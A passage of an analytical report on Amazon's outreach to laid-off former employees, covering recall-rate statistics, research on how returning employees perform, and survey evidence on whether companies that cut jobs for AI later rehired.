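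Recalls are especially common in manufacturing, construction, seasonal retail and small towns, according to the American Economic Association's *Back to work* (2017). Moscarini's example there is an electrician in a small town, who may have only a couple of companies to choose from. A software engineer in Seattle has many more, so the one-in-five figure may not hold for laid-off Amazon engineers.

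The 20% figure also depends on a correction to the survey data. Starting in 1996, the survey gave a worker's old employer a new code if the worker had been jobless for a full four-month interview period, unless the worker was on temporary layoff, so a return to that employer looked like a new job. Fujita and Moscarini estimated the missing returns from patterns in the early 1990s, which raised the recall rate for jobless spells of three months or more from 11% to 34%. Their estimate did not use information on whether a layoff was temporary, so it may have attributed some returns by workers on temporary layoff to permanently laid-off workers.

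A newer study, *Temporary Layoffs, Loss-of-Recall, and Cyclical Unemployment Dynamics* (Gertler, Huckfeldt and Trigari, 2026), avoids most of this problem. It used the same survey but looked only at people who were back at work within four months. About 76% of those on temporary layoff had returned to their old employer, compared with 7% of those who had lost their jobs permanently. The 7% figure is more relevant to Amazon, which gave people severance pay and no return date. But it leaves out everyone who was still looking for work after four months. If 60% of permanently laid-off workers found jobs in that time, about 4% of all permanently laid-off workers would have returned to their old employer.

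Fujita and Moscarini cite a study that is even closer to Amazon's case. It followed Massachusetts workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1990s and qualified for expensive retraining, which suggests that nobody expected them to return. About 4% went back to their former employers. Another study found that 19% of permanently separated workers in Austria did so, so the figure can vary a great deal with the country and the kind of separation.

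Neither Fujita and Moscarini nor Gertler and colleagues count people who took another job before going back, such as an engineer who left Amazon in April, spent four months at a start-up and returned in September. Visier would include them. Recalled workers in the survey usually went back to much the same work. Only 3% changed occupation, compared with more than half of those who joined a new employer. The recall studies therefore provide little evidence about companies that rehire people for a new kind of job.

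Fujita and Moscarini also give a figure more comparable to ADP's, because it is a share of hires. In US earnings records, recalls made up about 17% of all hires. A hire counts as a recall if the employer had paid the person two to four quarters earlier but not in the quarter just before. This definition misses short gaps and absences of much more than a year, which may be one reason the figure is about half of ADP's average.

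| Source | Figure | Share of whom? | What counts as a return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson, ADP data | 35% | US new hires, March 2025 | Any earlier time on the same payroll |
| US earnings records | 17% | All hires | Pay from the employer two to four quarters earlier, none in the last quarter |
| Visier | 5.3% | People laid off by large organisations | Rehired within 15 months |
| Fujita and Moscarini | Over 40% | People who became unemployed | Next job is with the same employer |
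| Fujita and Moscarini | About 20% | People who lost a job with no expectation of recall | Next job is with the same employer |
| Gertler and colleagues | 7% | Permanently separated people back at work within four months | Next job is with the same employer |
| Massachusetts study | 4% | Workers cut in mass layoffs, early 1990s | Recalled by the old employer |

### A base rate for Amazon

Visier's 5.3% rehire rate is a starting point for estimating how many people Amazon might rehire. At that rate, about 1,590 of the 30,000 people whose jobs Amazon cut would return, with 742 from the October 2025 round and 848 from the January 2026 round.

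Amazon could expect 1,590 rehires if it is about as interested in the people it laid off as other large employers are. It would not need a special campaign to reach that number, but it would need to do some recruiting, since the 142 organisations in Visier's data also had recruiters, and some of them presumably wrote to former staff.

It is too early to check the full number. Most people in the October round were on the payroll until at least late January, and most in the January round until late April, so fifteen months from those dates is April and July 2027. Returners in Visier's data came back after less than six months on average, so probably more than half of the 1,590 would be back by early December 2026. It would not be unusual if Amazon had already rehired 800 of the people it laid off. Neither Amazon nor any news outlet has reported how many it has rehired.

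At the Massachusetts rate of 4%, 1,200 people would return, and at the 7.5% that Visier uses for the finance industry, 2,250 would. Fujita and Moscarini's 20% would give 6,000, which is probably far too high for the reasons above. ADP's 35% can't be used for this estimate because ADP didn't measure what share of laid-off people return.

The true figure could be lower than 1,590. The 30,000 includes anyone who moved to another job at Amazon and never left. If 3,000 people did so, 5.3% of the remaining 27,000 would be about 1,430. Amazon would probably also have been most willing to rehire the people who transferred, so the rate for the rest may be below average.

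Age and length of service may matter too. *Recall over the Life Cycle* (2022) found that 60% of 55-year-olds' returns to work were recalls, compared with less than 30% for 25-year-olds, and that excluding seasonal jobs hardly changed the pattern. In Fujita and Moscarini's data, recalled workers had worked for their employer for an average of six years before losing the job, compared with three years for people who went elsewhere. Many of Amazon's engineers are probably young, and some, like Tom, had been there less than two years.

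Fortune (2023) reported a Glassdoor poll of 6,000 professionals in which 58% said they would never go back to a company that had laid them off. In technology, 46% said they would go back. Reluctance to return probably limits rehiring less than the poll suggests. If 46% of laid-off technology workers are willing to return and only about 5% do, most of the willing ones either get no offer or find something better first.

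The figure could also be higher. Amazon is still hiring for AI and cloud work, and its many offices and teams give laid-off people more possible openings than most companies would. It did not blame either large round of layoffs on poor performance, and the January round included senior engineers, whom teams might want back. The chances for laid-off managers are harder to judge, because Visier found that companies rehire managers more often than other staff, but Amazon has been trying to have fewer of them.

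The August emails would probably not change the total number of rehires much, even if they worked well. Suppose 500 of the 30,000 people whose jobs Amazon cut were AI specialists whom the agent organisation could use, and it rehired one in five. That is nearly four times Visier's rate, but only 100 people, or 0.3% of the 30,000. With or without the emails, a total between 1,000 and 2,500 by the summer of 2027 seems a reasonable guess.

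### Google and Salesforce

Google is the closest comparison for Amazon's AI jobs. About one in five of the software engineers it hired for AI work in 2025 were former employees. That share was larger than in earlier years, according to TechRadar's *Quite a few of the AI software engineers hired by Google*.

Google's 20% figure, like ADP's, is a share of hires, so it doesn't show how many of the people Google laid off got their jobs back. TechRadar doesn't report how many AI engineers Google hired, how many of them were returners, or whether the returners had resigned or lost their jobs. The share is lower than ADP's 31% average for all US hires, but that average probably includes seasonal workers such as ski instructors, so it is a poor comparison for AI engineers. Google was also hiring more people from rivals, including Amazon, so Amazon may have to compete with Google for its former employees.

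Like Amazon, the sales and customer service software company Salesforce made large cuts shortly before inviting people back. In January 2023, it said it would cut 8,000 jobs. That September, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, announced plans to hire 3,300 people and said many would be "boomerangs," or returning former employees. Salesforce held an event for 50 former employees during its annual conference, Business Insider reported.

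Benioff was mostly referring to former employees who had since joined other companies, not those Salesforce had just laid off. Bloomberg (2023) described boomerangs that way, and Benioff's examples were senior staff hired back from two other software companies, Snowflake and Twilio. The event was for people "employed in other companies". CRN's *Salesforce Hiring 3,300 Employees After Laying Off 8,000* said the new hires would also include some people Salesforce had recently let go. This is plausible, since Salesforce's messaging business, Slack, had already said it was open to hiring people who had worked there "at any time in the past", according to Fortune (2023). But none of these reports gives a number. At Visier's rate, 424 of the 8,000 would have returned, enough to fill about 13% of the 3,300 openings.

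Salesforce grew from 70,456 employees at the end of July 2023 to 72,682 six months later. That increase of 2,226 equals a little over a quarter of the jobs it had cut. Mitchell (2024), in *Salesforce Welcomes 1,800+ New Employees, Expects to Hire More*, treated the increase of 1,839 in the second half of that period as the number of people hired. But 1,839 is the net change, so Salesforce hired more people than that if anyone left during those three months.

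## Do returning employees do better than other new hires?

Returning employees seem to do slightly better than other new hires at first, but two large studies differ on how long this lasts. The evidence on returning employees who had lost their jobs is more limited, and it suggests that they do little or no better than other new hires.

### Why returning might help or hurt

*The generative mechanism of workplace boomerang behavior*, a 2026 study of why people return to former employers, lists the usual arguments for rehiring them: they bring new expertise and contacts, are a smaller risk, and cost less to train and onboard.

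*In with the Old?* (Keller, Kehoe and colleagues, 2021) puts most weight on knowledge of how an organisation works. Working there is the main way to learn who controls a budget or how to win a senior manager's support for a project, so an equally skilled outsider can lack that knowledge. The paper cites research showing that heart surgeons had worse results at hospitals where they had less experience, regardless of their overall experience.

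There are also reasons to expect returners to do worse. In *Welcome Back?*, Arnold, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020) point out that new leaders or new technology can make returners' old knowledge less useful, and that habits from another employer can interfere with their work. Someone who has left a company once may be more willing to leave it again. Newcomers also have more to learn, so they have more room to improve.

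### A health care company and a retailer

Keller and colleagues studied a large US health care company. Over eight years, they compared the annual performance ratings of 2,053 returners with those of 10,858 people new to the company, allowing for differences in pay grade, type of work, location and time in the job. Managers of similar jobs met each year to compare their ratings, which should have reduced favouritism.

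Returners were rated 0.09 standard deviations higher than newcomers. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average returner did better than about 54% of newcomers, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The lead rose to about 0.12 in jobs that demand more cooperation and concern for others, and to 0.15 in jobs with more administrative coordination, such as managing an IT project. It was also larger under long-serving managers and in teams with few recent hires, where newcomers probably meet more resistance. The researchers also expected a larger lead in jobs that depend more on group work, but didn't find one.

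Arnold and colleagues studied trainee store managers at a large American retailer. They compared 1,318 returners with 20,850 people hired from outside and 8,546 promoted from within. On a five-point rating scale, returners averaged 3.17 in their first year and outside hires averaged 3.13. By the third year, outside hires averaged 3.39 and returners 3.34. The returners had changed very little while away, and 62% got the same rating in their first review back as in their last one before leaving.

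The table converts the retailer's results to standard deviations, using the researchers' estimates of the gap in each year.

| | Keller and colleagues | Arnold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | 124 functions, including audit and market research | Trainee store management |
| Ratings at the start, compared with outside hires | 0.09 higher | 0.06 higher, which could be chance |
| Later ratings | Lead lasts through the first job, about two years | 0.10 lower in year two, 0.15 lower in year three |
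| Leaving | No clear difference in resignations | About twice the rate of outside hires |
| Promotion | 1.55 times the rate of outside hires | Slightly below the rate of outside hires |
| How returners had first left | 46% by choice, 53% through job cuts or the sale of a business | 95% by choice |

The first-year results are compatible, because the retailer's estimate is less precise and a true lead of 0.09 is well within its margin of error. The difference in later years may come from differences between the jobs. A trainee can probably learn a shop's routines in a year, after which a returner's earlier experience gives little advantage. Staff at the health care company told the researchers that it takes at least two years to really know the place. Amazon is probably more like the health care company, since its engineers use so many in-house tools.

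Neither study has much evidence on what happens after several years. At the health care company, the average first job lasted only about two years. At the retailer, the number of returning employees with a rating fell from 689 in the first year to 82 in the fourth, so the later averages are based on few people.

The retailer's raw figures also show a smaller gap than "twice the rate" of leaving suggests. By the end of the data, 36.6% of returners and 33.5% of outside hires had left, although those shares don't account for how long each person had worked there. Returners who left again tended to leave for the same kind of reason as the first time. At the health care company, managers promoted returners more often than newcomers but also dismissed them at 1.33 times the newcomers' rate. Keller and colleagues suggest that managers may give newcomers more time to settle in.

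Returners do less well when compared with employees who never left, who can often fill the same jobs. Keller and colleagues matched 266 returners with about 4,600 employees who had held the same jobs and stayed. Only 35% of the returners had better ratings than their matched colleagues. The returners had risen 0.71 pay grades since leaving, while those who stayed had risen 1.24. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study at an American professional services firm in which returners were happier, more committed and better paid than similar people who had stayed, but didn't perform better.

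### People who had lost their jobs

The averages combine people like Maya, the invented engineer who resigned from AWS, with people like Tom, whose role Amazon cut. Keller and colleagues knew how 509 of the returning employees in their study had left. Those who had resigned got ratings 0.29 standard deviations higher after returning than those who had not.

These 509 people averaged about 0.095 ahead of newcomers. Combining the two results gives a rough estimate that people who had resigned were about 0.25 ahead and the others about 0.04 behind. The average person who had resigned would therefore rank above roughly 60% of newcomers. The 0.04 deficit is too uncertain to mean much because it combines results from two separate calculations. Keller and colleagues similarly conclude that people who had left involuntarily should do no worse than other new hires. On this evidence, Amazon could expect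 Maya to do usefully better than the average newcomer and Tom to do about the same.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate layoffs, because the 53% includes people who left when the company sold part of its business. They often continue in the same job under a new owner, so they may have little in common with an engineer who spent the summer looking for work. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers took each person's last rating into account, so poor earlier ratings don't seem to explain it.

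The retail study is even less informative about layoffs. Among returners with a recorded reason for leaving, 5% had not left by choice, and the company had dismissed them for reasons such as frequent absence or breaking its rules. In *Should You Rehire an Employee Who Left Your Company?*, an article for managers, Arnold, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2021) wrote that their data "did not include layoffs", but they still recommended rehiring good performers whom a company had laid off. That advice may be sensible, but it is their judgement rather than a finding of the study.

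When Arnold and colleagues counted only returners who had left by choice, the first-year lead over outside hires grew from 0.04 to 0.11 points on the five-point scale, too large to attribute to chance. The lead still didn't last beyond the first year. Leaving out dismissed workers should account for only about 0.01 points of the increase, since they were about 5% of the group and scored about 0.26 points lower. The rest probably comes from leaving out the quarter of returners with no recorded reason for leaving, which makes the larger figure harder to trust.

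An earlier study of professional basketball players, which Arnold and colleagues discuss, also found that returning players did better if they had left by their own choice rather than the team's. The three studies therefore found the same pattern in very different workplaces, but none measured what happens to office workers after an ordinary layoff.

### Whom the employer invites back

Selection bias arises when employers or workers decide who ends up in each group being compared. If Amazon invites back only its best former engineers, they will compare well with ordinary new hires even if their earlier years at the company taught them nothing useful.

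The health care company was unusual because it did little to select among former employees. It didn't actively recruit them, and hiring managers couldn't see applicants' old ratings. Before they left, returners had performed slightly worse than their colleagues. The study is therefore a fairly good test of whether inside knowledge helps, but a poor guide to a campaign in which recruiters choose whom to email.

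Choosing people by their past work could easily matter more than whether they have worked for the company before. At the health care company, returners whose old ratings had been one standard deviation higher scored about 0.12 higher after coming back. At the retailer, they scored about 0.44 higher, although that figure doesn't adjust for anything else. Both figures are larger than the 0.09 lead that returners had on average. Amazon's returners could do noticeably better than newcomers mainly because recruiters used their files to choose them.

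Selection can also make returning workers unrepresentative of everyone who was laid off. If one in five laid-off workers is a high performer, Visier's rehire rates imply that more than one in three of those who return would be. A company that judged its layoffs only by the people who came back would overestimate how strong the laid-off group was.

The workers' own choices may have the opposite effect. An engineer who has been looking for work since April may be quicker to accept Amazon's invitation than one with three good offers. If outside employers hire the strongest candidates first, the people who return could be weaker than the average person Amazon laid off. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

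Ratings can also be biased, since a manager who argued for rehiring an old colleague may want to prove the decision right. But Keller and colleagues found that returners' ratings improved relative to newcomers' after a new manager took over, the opposite of what favouritism by the hiring manager would produce. They caution that their results are associations. A cleaner test would need a case where something close to chance decided who returned, and they couldn't find one.

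### Colleagues and trust

A returning employee depends on help from people who stayed. Few offices record who helps whom, but professional basketball records assists, which are passes that lead directly to a score. *Can You Go Home Again?* (Grohsjean, Dokko and Yang, 2024) counted assists in the National Basketball Association (NBA) from 1996 to 2019.

Returning players gave 12.7% more assists to their old teammates than newcomers did, and 10.3% more to teammates who had joined while they were away. But old teammates gave returning players 6.2% fewer assists than they gave newcomers, and the more recent teammates gave them 4.8% fewer.

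Grohsjean and colleagues suspect that old teammates resented the returning players, though they couldn't measure resentment directly. The shortfall in assists was 10.7% if the team had won fewer games after the player first left, and 21.5% if the player had since become an all-star elsewhere. The shortfall disappeared by the second season. Players coming back from an injury, who had been absent without leaving the team, got 3.1% more assists from their teammates than newcomers did, so absence alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

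An engineer can hold back help too, by taking three days to review a returner's code or by answering a question with a link to a manual. But people may resent a colleague who left for a rival and sympathize with one who was laid off, so Tom might get a warmer welcome than Maya. The basketball results don't support this idea, since old teammates treated traded players much like those who had left as free agents. However, a traded player goes straight to another well-paid job, while a laid-off engineer may not.

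Pay could also cause trouble. Visier found that people returning after a layoff got a 5% pay rise, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. Someone who took on Tom's work in January might reasonably be unhappy that he came back on a higher salary. Visier warns that rehiring after layoffs can hurt morale and lead others to leave, but its article doesn't quantify either effect.

Evidence is mixed on whether layoffs lower the output of the people who keep their jobs. *The Economic Performance of Survivors after Layoffs*, a 1986 study of similar industrial plants, found no effect on later productivity. Earlier laboratory experiments had often found that people became more efficient after seeing others laid off. The study suggests that its result differed because the plants laid people off by seniority and relied heavily on machinery. Amazon doesn't use seniority this way, and a programmer's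 output depends much less on equipment. Productivity is also a poor measure of trust, because people may work harder after a layoff for fear of being next.

Returners' trust in the employer is harder to judge because the health care, retail and basketball studies did not measure it. The nearest measure is the higher commitment among returners at the professional services firm, but people can be committed to their work or their team and still expect the company to cut their job again. Özer Torgalöz (2026) notes in *Being a Boomerang Employee* that research has concentrated on performance and retention and paid little attention to what returning is like for employees. That study looks at how returners make sense of their decision and rebuild their professional identity.

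Selection affects this question too. Some professionals told Glassdoor that they would never return to an employer after a layoff. If they mean it, any study of returners will leave out the people who trust the employer least. High trust among those who came back to Amazon would therefore be little evidence of trust among the thousands who didn't.

### AI engineers at Amazon

The health care company is the closest of these workplaces to Amazon's offices. Its jobs included computer systems analysts and IT project managers, though the study doesn't report results for software engineers. The company's returning employees had been away for 2.8 years on average, and only 4% went back to the same team. Tom would return after about six months, so his knowledge of the workplace would be fresher than theirs.

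At the retailer, the length of a returner's absence had almost no relation to their later ratings, and each additional year away went with a 12% lower rate of leaving again. Most of those absences were short, and the average was 1.8 years. Grohsjean, however, advises managers in an article for Bocconi University that a return after a long absence is more like a new hire.

Running a shop probably changes less in two years than building AI agents does, so the retail result may not apply to AI engineers. None of these studies measured how quickly knowledge of AI systems goes out of date, and figures for shop managers or basketball players are not a sound substitute. An engineer's knowledge of particular AI products plausibly goes out of date faster than their knowledge of how to get a design approved.

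Keller and colleagues think returners outperform newcomers because they know how to get things done inside the company, and that knowledge partly depends on who is still there. The few returners who went back to their old manager were rated about 0.35 standard deviations higher than other returners, a much bigger difference than returners' average lead over newcomers. Amazon has been removing layers of management since October 2025, so a former employee who comes back now is less likely to find their old manager still there.

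## Does the outreach show that the layoffs were a mistake?

The outreach doesn't show that Amazon's layoffs were a mistake. Recruiters could have sent much the same emails whether the company regretted the cuts, wanted different skills or was recruiting as usual. Even rehiring a laid-off employee would not prove that the layoff was wrong.

Suppose Tom, the invented engineer laid off in January 2026, returns in early November. Keeping him on for those nine months would have cost Amazon about $128,000 in salary and $30,000 in stock. Instead it paid about $52,000 in notice pay and severance, or about $106,000 less, before any sign-on bonus and the recruiters' time. It also went without his work. Amazon saved money if his old product had closed and his new job didn't exist until the autumn, but the layoff may have cost more than it saved if a team was short of an engineer all that time.

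A layoff can also be a mistake when nobody returns, because the people a company needs may have found better jobs.

### Five explanations for the emails

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon regrets cutting people it needed | It reopens the jobs it cut and first approaches the people who held them | Each returner's old and new team and duties, and the date the job reopened |
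| It is exchanging some skills for others | New jobs differ from the old ones, and so do the skills of most people hired | Skills required in the jobs cut and the jobs opened, and results of internal applications |
| This is ordinary recruiting | Recruiters wrote to former employees at a similar rate before the layoffs | Monthly counts of such emails since 2022, by unit |
| AI specialists are scarce | Jobs stay open for a long time, and recruiters search everywhere | Time taken to fill jobs, offers refused, and messages to people who never worked at Amazon |
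| It is refilling jobs on cheaper terms | The same work returns at lower pay, on contract or in a cheaper country | Pay, level, location and contract type before and after |

More than one explanation can be true. The AI agent organisation could be short of specialists while AWS Finance was filling an ordinary vacancy.

### Regret or a change of skills?

Some facts are consistent with Amazon regretting the layoffs. The cuts included applied scientists and senior engineers, and the agent organisation's emails went out about seven months after the January round, long enough for a team to notice which skills it lacked. CRN reported that Amazon also laid off a recruiter who specialised in finding mid-level and senior engineers in October 2025. Amazon might have kept that recruiter if it had expected to need many such engineers within a year, but it may have had too many recruiters.

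Other facts make it less likely that the outreach reflects regret. AWS formed the agent organisation only in March 2025, so many of the jobs there are probably new. No published account identifies a recipient who was laid off in either large round. Amazon made further cuts in October and December 2026, although a company can regret cuts to one team while cutting another.

The number of people who return would help show whether Amazon regrets the layoffs only if it were unusual. About 1,590 returns would be normal for a company that had laid off 30,000 people, so 1,500 would be little evidence of regret. It would be hard to explain 6,000 returns without regret, especially if most of those people went back to their old teams.

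The evidence that Amazon needed different skills is somewhat better. In June 2025, before either large round of layoffs, Jassy predicted that Amazon would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, so he didn't invent this explanation afterwards to defend them. The agent organisation's recruiters also chose people by their experience in AI and machine learning, as one would expect if Amazon needed different skills.

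Amazon also laid off people with AI experience, and the published job titles are too broad to show whether it was the wrong kind of experience. An efficient exchange of skills would also move suitable employees into new jobs at the company before they left, and Amazon gave most of those it laid off 90 days to look for one.

Internal applications from those 90 days would be especially useful evidence. If the agent organisation rejected laid-off AI specialists because they couldn't do the work, Amazon needed different people. If it had no openings until the summer, the problem was timing. If suitable people applied for open jobs and nobody considered them, Amazon paid severance to people it could have used, and it would be fair to call those layoffs a mistake.

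### Ordinary recruiting or a shortage of specialists?

The AWS Finance email and the growth in AWS's rehiring of former employees in 2022 are both consistent with ordinary recruiting. The agent organisation's drive was more targeted, but recruiters may run such drives every year without anyone leaking the emails. A count of these emails over several years would largely settle whether the 2026 outreach was unusual.

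A shortage of AI specialists could explain why recruiters in the agent organisation made a special effort to contact former employees. In 2025, Amazon's own recruiters listed pay, the office policy and the company's reputation in AI as obstacles to hiring. Other technology workers were easier to find, and Oracle had added to the supply by cutting about 21,000 jobs over the past year, according to Ramesh.

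Amazon has not made every concession that an employer desperate for staff might make. It still requires five days a week in the office, and the only shortened interview process in the published accounts was for AWS Finance. The agent organisation may have privately offered higher pay or other concessions. But if it filled most of its openings within a few weeks from ordinary applications, it was not short of candidates, and its recruiters probably wrote to former employees because those people were easy to find.

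### Is Amazon refilling jobs on cheaper terms?

In 2023 The Seattle Times reported that some people laid off by companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google were returning to their old work on contracts with lower pay, no benefits and an end date. The research firm Forrester expected companies to rehire in 2026 after AI layoffs, but abroad or at lower pay, according to ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring*.

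Nothing published about the 2026 emails shows that Amazon is finding cheaper replacements for the people it laid off. The accounts don't give the pay, level or contract type for any job. AI specialists are also unlikely to accept a pay cut, because many have other offers. A cheaper replacement would more likely be a contractor or a new employee in another country, and neither would show up in emails to former staff. Amazon could therefore be refilling some of the 30,000 jobs more cheaply even if everyone who answered the recruiters got a pay rise.

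The slow payout of a new stock grant is not evidence of cheaper terms, because it is Amazon's standard schedule for new hires.

### "Fired due to AI"

The headline of Ghosh's (2026) article on the Indian business site Trak.in, *Amazon Is Rehiring Ex-Employees Who Were Fired Due To AI Positions*, goes well beyond the reported facts. Most readers would take it to mean that these people lost their jobs because of AI and that Amazon was now giving them their jobs back.

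That reading would require evidence that Amazon had rehired people, that it had previously laid them off, and that AI had caused those layoffs. Ghosh's article establishes none of this. Ghosh reports that recruiters contacted former employees and that Amazon has not disclosed how many it may rehire. The article gives the size of the two large rounds of layoffs but doesn't attribute them to AI, and Jassy had denied that AI drove the first.

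The wording is also ambiguous. Ghosh may have meant that vacant AI positions were the reason for the rehiring, not for the firing. That reading is closer to the facts, but it still describes invitations as hires. "Fired" is also misleading because many readers associate it with misconduct or poor work.

Even if AI had caused the layoffs, hiring for these jobs would not show that AI had failed. Suppose Amazon replaced a team of customer service programmers with an AI system, then rehired some of them to build more AI systems because it wanted more AI. Hiring would show that AI had failed at the old work only if Amazon put people back on that work.

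### Did employers cut jobs because of AI?

The wider claim that employers cut jobs for AI and came to regret it raises three questions that need separate evidence: whether AI caused the cuts, whether AI can do the work, and whether the cuts benefited the employers. For example, a bank might lay off its translators because its managers expect AI to replace them, then find that it can't. Another bank might cut translators because business is bad, then find that AI handles the remaining work well.

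Employers attributed 87,714 US job cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Forkast reported. These figures rely on the reasons employers give, and citing AI can make a company sound modern instead of short of customers. Andrea Derler of Visier told Axios that AI can be a "very convenient explanation for layoffs". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as AI washing.

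Microsoft and Meta have given a different AI-related reason for layoffs, that they needed to free up cash as companies like them spend heavily on AI infrastructure, according to the Fortune article *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026).

Surveys give very different answers about how often AI leads to cuts:

- In a KPMG survey, 9% of chief executives of large US companies planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments, while 55% expected AI to increase their hiring, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026).
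- Of 321 customer service leaders who answered a survey in October 2025, 20% had cut staff because of AI, Gartner (2026) reported.
- In an international survey of about 1,000 business leaders, 39% had made people redundant as a result of deploying AI, according to Orgvue (2025), which sells workforce planning software.
- More than three-quarters of 600 human resources professionals reported layoffs due to technology such as AI, according to Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026). But the firm surveyed only people who had made layoffs in the past year.

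Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the questions and the people surveyed differ so much. The Careerminds figure is especially unsuitable for estimating how common AI layoffs are, because the survey excluded organisations that had laid off nobody.

Orgvue's later work suggests that AI is rarely the main cause of layoffs. In September 2025 it surveyed 300 US human resources managers about the primary reason for redundancies, and 43% gave economic conditions and 31% gave restructuring. In the same survey, 69% of human resources leaders said that companies were using AI to justify a broader range of changes (Orgvue, *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce*, 2026). Orgvue then analysed the annual reports of Fortune 500 companies and found that AI contributed to less than 10% of restructurings (Orgvue, *Fortune 500 companies struggling to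 deliver tangible benefits from AI*, 2026). Companies have less freedom to exaggerate in annual reports, which are legal documents, but they can still leave AI out.

### Is AI reducing employment in exposed occupations?

Payroll records don't depend on what managers choose to say. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP's payroll records to compare US occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

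The 13% estimate accounts for changes that affected a whole company. If a struggling retailer cut its young programmers and young shop assistants at the same rate, those cuts would not count as an effect of AI.

The best reply is that ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a period of rapid hiring. If companies cut back harder on junior programmers than on other junior staff for those reasons, the researchers could have mistaken some of that for an effect of AI. They found a similar pattern when they left out technology companies and computer jobs, so those reasons probably don't explain the whole decline.

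*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found no discernible disruption to overall US employment in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The two studies are compatible because young people in exposed occupations are such a small part of the workforce that a large fall in their employment hardly changes the national figures.

Reports from employers and workers are also mixed. S&P Global surveyed private companies worldwide and found that the share reporting AI-related job losses over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. The survey counted companies, not jobs, so a firm that lost two jobs weighs as much as one that lost 2,000. Gallup asked employees whether their organisations were growing or shrinking. Where the employer had adopted AI, 34% reported expansion and 23% reported reductions, compared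 with 28% and 16% elsewhere. The gap was almost the same, at 11 and 12 points, but employees at organisations with AI were more likely to report each kind of change. Amazon fits that pattern, though so would many large technology companies without AI.

None of this explains why Amazon cut any particular job. The payroll study's strongest result is about early-career workers, and a company can employ fewer of them without layoffs by hiring fewer graduates. Amazon's January cuts included senior and principal employees, the kind of experienced workers whose employment had held up in the study.

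### Three in ten hiring managers

The survey Ramesh cited comes from Robert Half, a staffing firm. In it, three in ten US hiring managers who had cut positions after implementing AI later rehired for the same or similar roles.

Robert Half has worded the result in two ways. *Navigating the AI era* gives the figure as "3 in 10 who eliminated positions after implementing AI". *The AI hiring paradox* gives it as "3 in 10 employers", which could mean three in ten of all employers. The narrower wording matches what Ramesh reported and is more plausible.

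Robert Half surveyed more than 2,000 hiring managers but doesn't say how many had eliminated positions. If 400 of 2,000 had done so, three in ten of them would be 120 people, or 6% of the full sample. The margin of error for a random sample of 400 would be about 4.5 percentage points either way.

An independent research firm conducted the survey, probably in November 2025. Robert Half's *More than three-quarters of U.S. small businesses are confident about hiring* (2026) gives that date and reports the same share of small businesses that expect AI to add jobs (41%) as *The AI hiring paradox*. If the date is right, the answers describe managers' experience with the AI tools of 2025 or earlier. Those tools have improved a good deal since, so AI may now be able to do some of the work that managers gave back to people then.

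The figure also counts managers rather than jobs, so a manager who cut ten positions and restored one counts as much as a manager who restored all ten. It doesn't show whether the same people came back, since a company can refill a job with someone new. It also implies that about seven in ten managers had not restored positions.

A companion survey in Canada gives more information about why employers restored jobs. According to HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, 34% of Canadian hiring managers who had eliminated positions after implementing AI had added back the same or very similar ones. Managers could give several reasons, and the two most common, at 38% each, were that AI needed more human oversight than expected and that business demand had increased. The first reason is evidence about what AI can do. But a company that needs more staff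 because demand has grown may have been right to cut the jobs when it did.

Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and its page on AI also advertises staffing services. This makes the missing sample size more important, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Orgvue's 2026 survey found a similar figure, 32%, for organisations that had made redundancies on the promise of AI savings and then had to rehire. Orgvue doesn't give the number of such organisations either, and it sells software for planning these decisions.

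Another popular figure comes from its 2025 survey, in which 55% of leaders who had made people redundant because of AI said they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies. A leader who had cut 50 people and regretted three of those choices could have given that answer. HR Reporter changed this to 55% who said that cutting labour was "the wrong decision". Forrester has also used a figure of 55% for companies that regretted replacing staff with automation. That figure probably comes from the same survey, in which case it is not separate evidence.

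Forecasts of rehiring deserve less weight than any of these surveys. In February 2026, Gartner predicted that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. In September, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30% of the employees they had laid off because of AI. The first forecast could come true even if each company rehired only one person, and it would be hard to check because the job titles would be different.

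Ford is a clearer example of AI falling short. Forkast reported that Ford installed about 900 AI cameras for quality control, found that they missed defects experienced people would catch, and rehired roughly 300 to 350 veteran engineers. This is good evidence that the system couldn't do the inspection work alone, but it doesn't show that Ford had laid off those engineers because of AI.

### Did the cuts pay off?

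Gartner also surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Among companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported reducing their workforces, Angelo wrote. But companies with high returns from the technology had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those with low or negative returns.

The survey supports the conclusion that cutting jobs didn't distinguish the companies that did well from those that did badly. That is weaker than the headline on Angelo's article, which says that layoffs driven by automation are failing to generate returns. Some cuts may have saved a lot of money while others did damage. Companies may also have cut jobs before the technology had time to produce results.

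Careerminds asked more directly about money, but its heading, that 75% of organisations found that AI redundancies cost more than they saved, doesn't match the figures beneath it. In those figures, 30.9% said that bringing roles back had cost more than they saved, 42.4% broke even and 26.7% came out ahead. Breaking even is a poor result after a layoff, but it isn't a loss. Careerminds sells workforce planning and support services for laid-off workers, so it also benefits if employers think layoffs need more care.

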